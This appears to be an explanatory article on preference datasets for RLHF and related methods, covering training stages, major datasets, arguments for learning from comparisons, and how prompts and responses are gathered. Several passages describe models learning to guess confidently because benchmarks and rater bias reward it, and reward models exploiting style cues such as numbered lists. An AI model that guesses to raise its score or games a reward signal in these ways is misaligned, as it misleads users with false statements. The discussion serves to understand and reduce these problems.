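# Preference datasets for reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback: why they are used, how they are built and how their design affects results

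## What a preference dataset contains and where it is used

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt (the text given to a language model), two or more responses to it, and a label recording a judgement that one response is better than another. Developers use these datasets to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

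The more familiar kind of training data for an assistant is supervised data, which pairs each prompt with one answer for the model to copy. An invented example shows the same prompt in both the supervised and preference forms.

| | Supervised record | Preference record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn? | Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn? |
| Response | The tree stops making chlorophyll, the green pigment, and yellow pigments that were there all along show through. | Chosen: The green goes away, so you see other colours. |
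| | | Rejected: The leaves soak up yellow light as the days get shorter. |

Training on the supervised record teaches the model to reproduce that answer as closely as it can. Training on the preference record instead makes responses like the chosen one more likely relative to responses like the rejected one. The label is only relative: the chosen response in the table is vague, and it was chosen because the other response is false. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that a model can still learn from a good label even when, as sometimes happens, every response to a prompt is wrong.

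Nearly all developers of chat models first train the model to imitate example answers and only then train it on preferences. "Training without supervised imitation" is therefore a fair description of the preference data, but mostly wrong as a description of how developers produce a chat model.

### Pretraining, imitation and feedback

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers train a model on a huge body of text, largely from the web, to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capital of Germany.

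Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, turns the base model into one that answers. The task is still to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers, and only the tokens of the answer count. For a prompt $x$ and a given answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

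Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the answer's $t$-th token after the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum covers only the tokens of the written answer, so it includes none of the model's own outputs.

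The probability of a whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, researchers call this distribution over responses the policy, and they use the same word for the language model they are training.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a whole response, the response receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. For a chat assistant, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number for a prompt and response. Developers train the reward model on preference data until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

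A rater is the person or AI model that labels the responses. Some raters give each response a score (a rating), some put several responses in order (a ranking), and some just pick the better of two. Most training methods take preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response to the same prompt, so dataset builders convert ratings and rankings into pairs. Training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are people and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the rater is an AI model. The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues remark that people say "RLHF" even when there is no human rater or no reinforcement learning, and they prefer "learning from preferences".

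Responses in a preference dataset are on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. Strictly, on-policy responses must come from the current version of the model. Lambert describes a looser usage among people who work with preference data, who also count responses from a recent checkpoint of the same model, such as the one produced by SFT. In either sense, a dataset can be on-policy for the company that collected it but off-policy for someone who uses it to train a different model.

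### The usual order of training

The standard sequence comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was made, starting with GPT-3, a base model, and a team of about 40 contractors.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
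2. **Preference collection.** Models from the project, mostly the SFT models, wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine without ties contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yielded a good deal of data.
3. **Reward model.** Starting again from an SFT model, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which response in a pair the contractors had preferred.
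4. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy began as a copy of the SFT model. It answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, which carried no human labels at all, and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then updated the policy. A KL penalty, which is a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the SFT model, held it near its starting point.

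The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result made the method famous, but it compares a model trained with the whole sequence to one with no fine-tuning, so by itself it doesn't show how much the preference data added to the imitation.

In the last stage, the responses in the preference dataset are no longer used directly and affect training only through the reward model. Some developers use a preference dataset only for its prompts. For its reinforcement learning, the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes only the prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and scores the policy's responses with an existing open reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on the stored pairs, without a reward model or newly sampled responses. The pipeline in *From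 Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) uses DPO on 195,123 examples, after SFT on about 3.0 million.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely run the sequence only once, because developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models as the policy changes.

Training starts with imitation because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to earn more reward than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that was supposed to issue search queries but had not yet gone through SFT. Its queries were malformed and all failed the format check in the same way, so every attempt got the same reward and there was nothing to reinforce. That reward came from an automatic check, but a reward model has a milder version of the same problem if the policy's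 responses are all equally useless.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind HH-RLHF, describes a well-known partial exception to starting from an SFT model. It reports that fine-tuning happened purely through reinforcement learning. However, the starting model had gone through context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a certain prompt as it would with it. Here the prompt consisted of example dialogues with a helpful assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues regard this as much closer to prompting than to a supervised stage, which seems right, but example answers still shaped the model that reinforcement learning began from.

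### The datasets since 2017

The approach predates chat assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also rate the clips as equal or say they couldn't compare them, and the researchers discarded the comparisons that contractors couldn't make. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a demonstration to copy or a hand-written formula for a good backflip.

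*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the idea to text, using pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. It started from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries, an approach InstructGPT adopted in 2022. HH-RLHF, also from 2022, moved to open conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at every turn, and continued from the one they found more helpful. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* reply, so these dialogues get worse as they go on.

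In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sort the general-purpose datasets that followed into generations. They place HH-RLHF in the earliest and fault it for weak models and light quality control. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and Nectar, another dataset from that year, used GPT-4 in place of human raters. The chip company NVIDIA kept human raters for its HelpSteer series but required them to pass a course and trial assignments first. For HelpSteer3-Preference, it drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for code. Wang and colleagues are NVIDIA researchers ranking their own dataset against its rivals, so their judgments of quality, though not their chronology, call for some caution.

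For Nectar and the first HelpSteer, the table below shows the number of samples that Ivison and colleagues list for their own experiments. The units differ from row to row, and one ranked prompt can yield many pairs.

| Dataset | Year | Raters | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari clips | 2017 | Contractors | Hundreds to thousands of comparisons per task |
| Reddit summaries | 2020 | Contractors | 64,832 comparisons |
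| InstructGPT | 2022 | Contractors | About 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 responses ranked at a time |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Crowdworkers | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmfulness |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts, 4 responses each |
| Nectar | 2023 | GPT-4 | 180,099 samples |
| HelpSteer | 2023 | Trained human raters | 9,270 samples |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Trained human raters | 9,125 comparisons |
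| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Trained human raters, many of them specialists | 40,476 comparisons |

### Preference training in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, RLHF was nearly a synonym for everything done to a language model after pretraining. It is now one part of that work, which the September 2026 version of Lambert's book divides among three methods. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to put into a formula, with a smaller gain in ability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. It needs no preference data because the check supplies the reward.

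Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used the three in that order, with about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, put most of their effort into checkable problems and used preference-based reward models only in a final round, to polish the result. Several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes train a set of specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training entirely for reasoning and for agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions).

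Preference data is still used for tasks where no program can check the output. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and originality can't be checked against a correct answer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading companies still rely on such data. Lambert writes that these companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, that their balance of human and AI raters is unknown, and that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

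## Arguments for learning from comparisons rather than fixed answers

Training a model to imitate example answers is simpler than training it on judgements of responses. An example answer gives the model a target for every token, whereas a judgement of a whole response doesn't show which parts were good, and human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) discusses three reasons why developers of chat models still use judgements, the last of which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Other researchers add that judging a response is easier than writing one, and that a model trained only on other people's text gets no practice at continuing its own.

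Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in that the model learns from judgements instead of answers to copy, and the model itself wrote the text being judged. Training directly on a stored preference dataset makes only the first change, unless the responses are on-policy. Several of the arguments for learning from comparisons support training on the model's own text more than they support using judgements.

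### Many answers can be equally good

Most questions have many good answers, but an SFT example contains only one. Training makes each token of that answer more probable and the alternatives less probable, including good paraphrases. Goldberg adds that the written answer may use a phrasing that is hard for the model to learn, even when the model could already produce an equally valid phrasing. A rater comparing responses can accept any wording.

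Goldberg finds this intuitive but not very convincing, because SFT works well in practice. The loss function may explain why it does. Suppose half of all writers would answer a question with "Paris" and the other half with "It's Paris". Over many such examples, the model minimizes its loss by giving each wording a probability of one half, so it learns the distribution of good answers even though each example shows only one.

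A narrower version of the argument is stronger. The SFT loss weights every token equally, regardless of how much each one matters. If the example answer is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", a model inclined to write the same sentence with the year 1887 has a high loss on only a token or two. A model inclined to write "It was in 1889 that the tower opened" may have a high loss on several, although its answer is correct and a rater would prefer it.

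One reader replied to Goldberg that comparisons solve this problem with or without reinforcement learning. That seems right, so this is the most direct argument for preference data itself.

### Comparisons include negative examples

Supervised data shows the model only what to do, while judgements can also show it what not to do. In learning theory, this makes a large difference. Goldberg's version of this argument involves a demonstrator who withholds examples, through malice or neglect. For example, a teacher might have a rule that allows either every whole number or every whole number except one, and show the learner only allowed numbers. If the teacher never shows 7, the learner may become convinced that 7 is forbidden when it isn't. The learner can correct this mistake by asking whether 7 is allowed, as long as the teacher has to answer truthfully.

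Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a related result about generating text. In their setting, there is an unknown, infinite set of valid strings, and the learner knows only a list of candidate sets to which it belongs. The learner sees random valid strings and must then generate new ones. The researchers ask for two things as the number of examples grows:

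- **Consistency:** the learner generates only valid strings.
- **Breadth:** it can generate every valid string that it hasn't yet seen.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that consistency alone is always achievable if the candidates can be numbered one after another, but their algorithm loses breadth as it sees more data. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most lists of candidates, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, can't achieve both consistency and breadth from valid strings alone. In the number game, a learner that generates every unseen number may produce the forbidden one, while a learner that avoids some numbers to be safe may be avoiding allowed ones. When the learner also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid, both goals become achievable for any such list. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore suggest that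 feedback after pretraining could be crucial for reducing false statements without making a model's output too narrow.

The theorem's setting differs considerably from a real preference dataset. The theorem describes what happens in the limit of unlimited data, and its negative examples are definitely invalid, whereas a rejected response is only worse than the chosen one. In a stored dataset, the people who build it, rather than the learner, decide which responses to compare, and they can easily leave out the mistakes that a particular model tends to make. Goldberg's version of the argument calls for judgements of the model's own responses.

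Imitation also provides some negative feedback. Probabilities sum to one, so making the example answer more probable makes other responses less probable. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) analysed a variant of SPIN, a method that labels the human-written answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected without anyone comparing the two. With a linear loss, the average update is exactly the same as in SFT. Simply labelling the model's output as bad adds nothing, so the value of negative feedback has to come from somebody's judgement of the particular response.

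### Facts the model does not know

Schulman's argument, as Goldberg presents it, concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory, not tasks such as summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. A pretrained model can produce some facts and not others, and the people who write example answers don't know which. If an example answer gives the birthplace of a minor politician, for instance, its writer doesn't know whether the model could have produced that fact.

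- If the model already has the fact, SFT teaches it to answer such questions from what it learned in pretraining, which is what the developers want.
- If the model doesn't have the fact, SFT raises the probability of that birthplace anyway. The model may just memorize one more fact. But it may also learn a more general habit of naming a plausible place whether or not it has the fact.

Researchers call a plausible but false statement of this kind a hallucination. Goldberg argues that reinforcement learning discourages hallucination because made-up answers are mostly wrong and will earn low scores in the long run. He concludes that developers *must* use it for questions of this kind. He also argues that when people train an open model to copy ChatGPT's answers, the two models have different facts, so the copy learns to answer questions for which it lacks the facts and to decline others that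 it could have answered.

The conclusion holds only if developers cannot tell which facts the model has, training on facts it lacks produces a general habit of guessing, and the feedback rates a wrong answer below an admission of ignorance. Readers who replied to Goldberg questioned the second premise. They suggested that fine-tuning may simply add the new facts, as pretraining does, if it updates all of the model's weights.

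### What a wrong answer should cost

Whether feedback discourages guessing depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the threshold is 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, so answering is better than saying "I don't know". At 70%, the expected reward is $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, so "I don't know" is better. With $c = 0$, guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

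Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for tests of language models. They would state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and set the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. (Their text gives 2 as the penalty for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

A ranking doesn't contain this information. Putting a right answer first, "I don't know" second and a wrong answer last is correct for every positive $c$, so the ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1. The scores a reward model produces reflect how consistently raters choose one response over another. In the usual method, the difference between two scores corresponds to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first response. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time,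 and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 75% of the time. The differences are then about 2.2 and 1.1. If the scores are rescaled so that a right answer is worth 1 more than "I don't know", a wrong answer is worth only 0.5 less, and guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one third. No rater chose that threshold, and it doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer might do.

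Raters may even rank answers in the wrong order. The review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this bias. If raters prefer a confident false answer to "I don't know", then $c$ is negative and training rewards the model for guessing, however low its confidence.

Goldberg suggests a very high reward for right answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers, but he gives no numbers and says this is hard to get right. He adds that a model that never produces "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, so he proposes teaching the phrase through supervised examples first. The reinforcement learning he argues for therefore still depends on some imitation.

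### Evidence on imitation and made-up facts

One reader objected that InstructGPT's results contradict Schulman's argument, and the numbers do appear to support the objection. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, reports that the rate of made-up information fell from 41.4% for GPT-3 to 7.8% after imitation (the SFT model), then rose to 17.2% after reinforcement learning (InstructGPT). Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for InstructGPT, in results that pool three model sizes.

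However, these rates cover only tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where "made up" means that the information isn't in the text. Goldberg explicitly leaves such tasks out of the argument. The rates refute the claim that reinforcement learning always makes a model more factual than SFT does, but they don't measure how factual a model is when it answers from memory.

Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions with no accompanying text to consult. Many are about common myths, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. The table gives the results for the largest models, scored by other models trained for the purpose. In half of the tests, the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain. Such a reply counts as true but uninformative.

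| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary prompt: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Told to decline unless certain: true | 43.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| Told to decline unless certain: true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

The last column shows the PPO model that OpenAI called InstructGPT, which was trained with some pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning. With the ordinary prompt, both PPO models do much better than the SFT model. But when the prompt tells the models to decline unless certain, InstructGPT gives true answers less often than the SFT model. This test is closer to Schulman's argument, although it concerns popular falsehoods, which may well have appeared in a model's pretraining text, more than facts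 the model never learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the proposed mechanism directly. They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short factual questions, such as where a place is located. To determine which facts the model already had, they asked each question with ten prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown.

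The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. But after 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly, down from 37.5% at the early stopping point. Its accuracy on questions that the base model reliably got right fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

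Across all the datasets, a simple linear formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here accuracy is in percent, and $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce. Learning known facts raised accuracy about as much as learning unknown ones lowered it. The pattern also appeared on seven kinds of question absent from the training data. For instance, learning unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a general habit of guessing rather than simply adding the new facts.

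But the same experiments count against the claim that developers must use reinforcement learning. Stopping early, removing the unknown facts, or replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" each prevented most of the damage. When half the facts in the dataset were unknown, the model trained with "I don't know" answers answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the change, the model answered every question and got 43.0% right. Relabelling therefore reduced right answers from 43% to about 36% of all questions, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. Under the reward rule above, the relabelled version scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2.

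This remedy uses only supervised examples, but developers must find out what the model knows, which Goldberg assumed they couldn't do. Finding this out took more than 15 million model runs for the full dataset, and developers would have to repeat the process for each new model. The study also covered only one model and short answers. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models still applied the lesson by keeping their fine-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

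Other studies broadly agree about the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions in the way that unfamiliar questions were answered in their fine-tuning data. That would explain why "I don't know" labels work. The paper also reviews evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

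Preference training can also contribute to hallucination. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making chat models more factual, found causes of hallucination in both SFT and the reinforcement learning that follows. In SFT, more accurate example answers didn't necessarily make the model more accurate, which fits Schulman's argument if the facts were new to the model. In reinforcement learning, training for helpfulness can favour long, detailed responses, which have more room for false claims. Gekhman and colleagues say DPO may also introduce new facts, though they didn't test this. A chosen response written by a stronger model can contain as many facts new to the trained model as an SFT example.

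Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining. They prove that a base model whose probabilities fit its training data well will make false statements even if the data contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the expected rate of false answers is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% wrong. So although SFT can make guessing worse, the guessing starts in pretraining.

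Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after later training because of how developers measure progress. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". This is the case $c = 0$, in which a model always does best to guess. They also note that RLHF, RLAIF and DPO have reduced some false statements, such as common misconceptions. They offer a theory of incentives and don't compare SFT with reinforcement learning experimentally. Still, the theory reveals the weak point in Schulman's argument, which is that reinforcement learning discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know".

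### Judging a response is easier than writing one

Many people can tell a gripping story from a dull one but couldn't write a gripping one themselves. Similarly, the contractors who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip only had to recognize progress towards one. On tasks like these, raters can teach a model, by comparing its outputs, to do better than any example they could produce themselves.

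People can judge easily only when they can see what is wrong. Finding a false date in a long, confidently written biography may take longer than writing a short, accurate one. Raters who don't check the facts will judge the style instead.

Swamy and colleagues examine a different version of the idea, in which judging is easier for a *model* to learn. They first ask why the separate reward model in RLHF should help, since it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements. Training the policy directly on the pairs, as DPO does, should work just as well, and they prove that it does under idealized conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same range of preferences.

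In practice, DPO worked better when the researchers trained a reward model first. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. For one version, they ran DPO directly on the stored human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. The second version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. When the researchers varied the amount of human data, its advantage stayed at around 10 to 12 percentage points.

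Their explanation is that judging text well can take a simpler function than writing it well, and that neural networks learn simple functions from less data. They illustrate this with a maze. A model that judges routes only has to learn that reaching the goal without going through a wall is better than anything else, while a model that finds routes has to learn which way to turn at every point. Once the judging model is trained, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that it scores highly.

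If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When summaries were only two words long, the extra step improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It didn't help when summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular human-written summary, a case where a perfect judge would need to know that summary and could write it out. In the ordinary summarization task, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as ones the same size as the policy, which also suggests that judging was easier than writing.

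These tests all concern summarization, and the researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives. The tests also compare two ways of using the same preference pairs, so the main results don't show that pairs are better than example answers. Inverse reinforcement learning learns a judge from example answers, and Swamy and colleagues cite work in which it did better than ordinary SFT. Their argument therefore supports learning a judge first, from whatever data. DPO on stored pairs skips that step and, according to them, faces the same difficulty as learning to write directly.

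### A model in use continues its own text

During SFT, the model always continues an answer that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues from tokens it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. An early mistake in a response may put the model in a situation unlike any in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely.

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens when it continues correct text. If it always recovers immediately, a response of 100 tokens will contain one mistake on average. In the worst case, it never recovers, so every token after the first mistake is also wrong and the average rises to about 37. While mistakes are still rare, the worst-case total grows roughly with the square of the response's length. Research on imitation in robotics reached the same conclusion about systems such as a driving system that drifts away from the roads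 in its training data. Training the system on situations it gets itself into, with corrections from an expert, can make the growth linear.

It isn't clear how well the comparison with driving applies to language models, because a car can steer back onto the road but a model can only add tokens. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt the standard claim that a model benefits from learning to recover from its own mistakes, unless it has some way to backtrack. A model can, however, write out a correction, as reasoning models often do. It has little chance to learn this from polished example answers, which seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. But language models often recover from mistakes without special training, so the problem is less severe than in the worst case.

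The remedy for exposure bias is to train the model on text it has generated itself. Preference pairs provide such text only when their responses are on-policy. When the responses come from other models, DPO has the same mismatch as SFT, because the policy still learns from text it didn't generate. Developers could also reduce the mismatch without comparisons by having a person or a stronger model correct the policy's own responses, then using the corrected versions for SFT.

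## Collecting prompts and candidate responses

Before rating begins, the builders of a preference dataset have to choose the prompts and decide who or what will answer them. These choices matter because raters can only compare the responses they are given. If all the responses to a prompt share the same mistake, no labelling method can teach the model to avoid it.

UltraFeedback is a good case to follow in detail because Cui and colleagues describe every step and because later datasets reuse its prompts.

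### Choosing the prompts

Cui and colleagues wanted prompts that require four abilities: following instructions, being helpful, being truthful, and being honest, by which they mean expressing doubt when the model is unsure. They took all 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.

| Source | Type of prompt | Number taken |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared | 20,000 |
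| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that an AI model rewrote to make them harder | 10,000 |
| UltraChat | Conversations written by AI models | 10,000 |
| FLAN | Standard language-processing tasks | 3,000 that call for step-by-step reasoning, and 10 from each of many other tasks |
| FalseQA | Questions that rest on a false premise | The whole training set |
| TruthfulQA | Questions about popular misconceptions | All |

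The last three sources together supply about 24,000 prompts. FLAN and TruthfulQA come with reference answers, which make it easier to judge whether a response's confidence matches its accuracy. TruthfulQA is also a benchmark, so testing a model on it after training on these prompts may give misleading results. The researchers removed the 48 prompts they found that shared a run of 13 words with three other test sets.

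The choice of prompts limits what a model can learn from the dataset. UltraFeedback contains only single-turn exchanges, and its builders didn't deliberately include prompts about safety. A chat model they trained on it still trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, on math and code. They suspect that the base model was too weak and that the dataset had too little math and code.

A reward model is also most reliable on the kinds of prompt it learned from. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that reinforcement learning often became unstable or collapsed when they used prompts unlike those in the reward model's preference data. They therefore used a subset of the preference data's prompts for reinforcement learning. They also removed math and competitive programming prompts, for which automatic checks give a more reliable reward. In an early experiment,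 keeping the math prompts lowered the trained model's score on a competition math test by 2%.

### Seventeen models, four per prompt

To answer the prompts, Cui and colleagues assembled a pool of 17 models:

- **Commercial models:** GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard.
- **Models built on Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2:** Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 33B, two sizes of UltraLM, three of WizardLM and three of Llama 2 Chat.
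- **Other open models:** MPT 30B Chat, Falcon 40B Instruct, StarChat and Pythia 12B.

Each prompt went to four of the 17 models, chosen at random, which gave about 256,000 responses. Each model therefore answered about 15,000 prompts, and any two models had about 2,800 prompts in common. One prompt, which asked for the best time of day to take vitamin D, went to Falcon 40B, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM 13B. GPT-4's answer came only third for following the instruction.

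The pool includes several sizes of the same model to reduce spurious correlations between style and quality. Models have recognizable habits of style, such as a cheerful greeting or a numbered list. Suppose only the best model in a pool uses numbered lists. Its responses usually win, so a reward model can predict most of the labels by detecting lists, and reinforcement learning will then produce lists whether or not the content is good. Llama 2 Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters write in much the same style but differ in quality. When all three are in the pool, that style appears in both good and bad responses, so a reward model has to rely on other features to predict the labels.

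This remedy covers only some styles. The pool contains no weak GPT models, and the GPT models scored best on average on every quality that Cui and colleagues measured, so text in the style of GPT-4 still tends to win. The argument for mixing model sizes is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, because its experiments only compare ways of scoring the responses.

Cui and colleagues added more variety through the system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's text. For each quality, they wrote one guiding principle by hand and had GPT-4 write ten more. For each response, they drew a principle at random from those assigned to the prompt's source. One honesty principle encourages phrases such as "I guess" and allows the answer "I don't know". Another tells the model to end with its confidence as a percentage. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore differ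 because of the principle as well as the model, which weakens the link between a model's style and its quality. Some responses also follow instructions the user never gave, so a model later trained on these pairs without the system prompts may learn to add a confidence percentage to answers for no apparent reason.

### More responses per prompt

Nectar, also from 2023, has more responses for each prompt. It contains 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. A set of $n$ responses contains

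$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 21 for seven. Nectar therefore yields about 3.8 million pairs, against at most 384,000 for UltraFeedback. It has ten times as many pairs from only five times as many responses.

The extra pairs are less useful than the same number of unrelated pairs because, once seven responses are ranked, the six comparisons between neighbours determine the other fifteen, and each response appears in six pairs. Twenty-one pairs from 21 different prompts would show a model a much wider range of text, but would need 42 responses instead of seven.

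The models that wrote Nectar's responses include GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 7B, according to The Decoder. If a few models with very different abilities write most of the responses, a reward model can get many pairs right by recognizing which model wrote each response. Zhu, Frick and colleagues list ShareGPT and FLAN among Nectar's sources in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, the description published with the chat model that Nectar was built for. UltraFeedback also uses both sources, so the two datasets probably share some prompts.

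Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model on Nectar, then used it to train a policy starting from another open model, Openchat 3.5. The policy never trained directly on the stored responses, as it would have with DPO, so it mattered less that other models had written them.

### Responses from the model under development

The paired replies in HH-RLHF, like most of the responses ranked for InstructGPT, came from the developer's own models. The advantage is that the data contains mistakes that the model being trained makes. For example, a small model may often lose track of a long instruction, while large models from outside almost never do. Pairs of responses from those large models would then contain few examples of the mistake that most needs correcting.

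Using the model's own responses also has drawbacks. These responses become less relevant as the model changes, and they tend to be similar. If two responses are nearly the same, the rater has little basis for preferring one, and neither can be much better than what the model usually produces.

Sampling more responses to a prompt widens the average gap between the best and worst scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, this gap is about 1.1 standard deviations for two responses, 2.1 for four and 3.3 for twelve. When the model answers very consistently, however, the standard deviation is small, and even the best and worst of twelve responses may be hard to tell apart.

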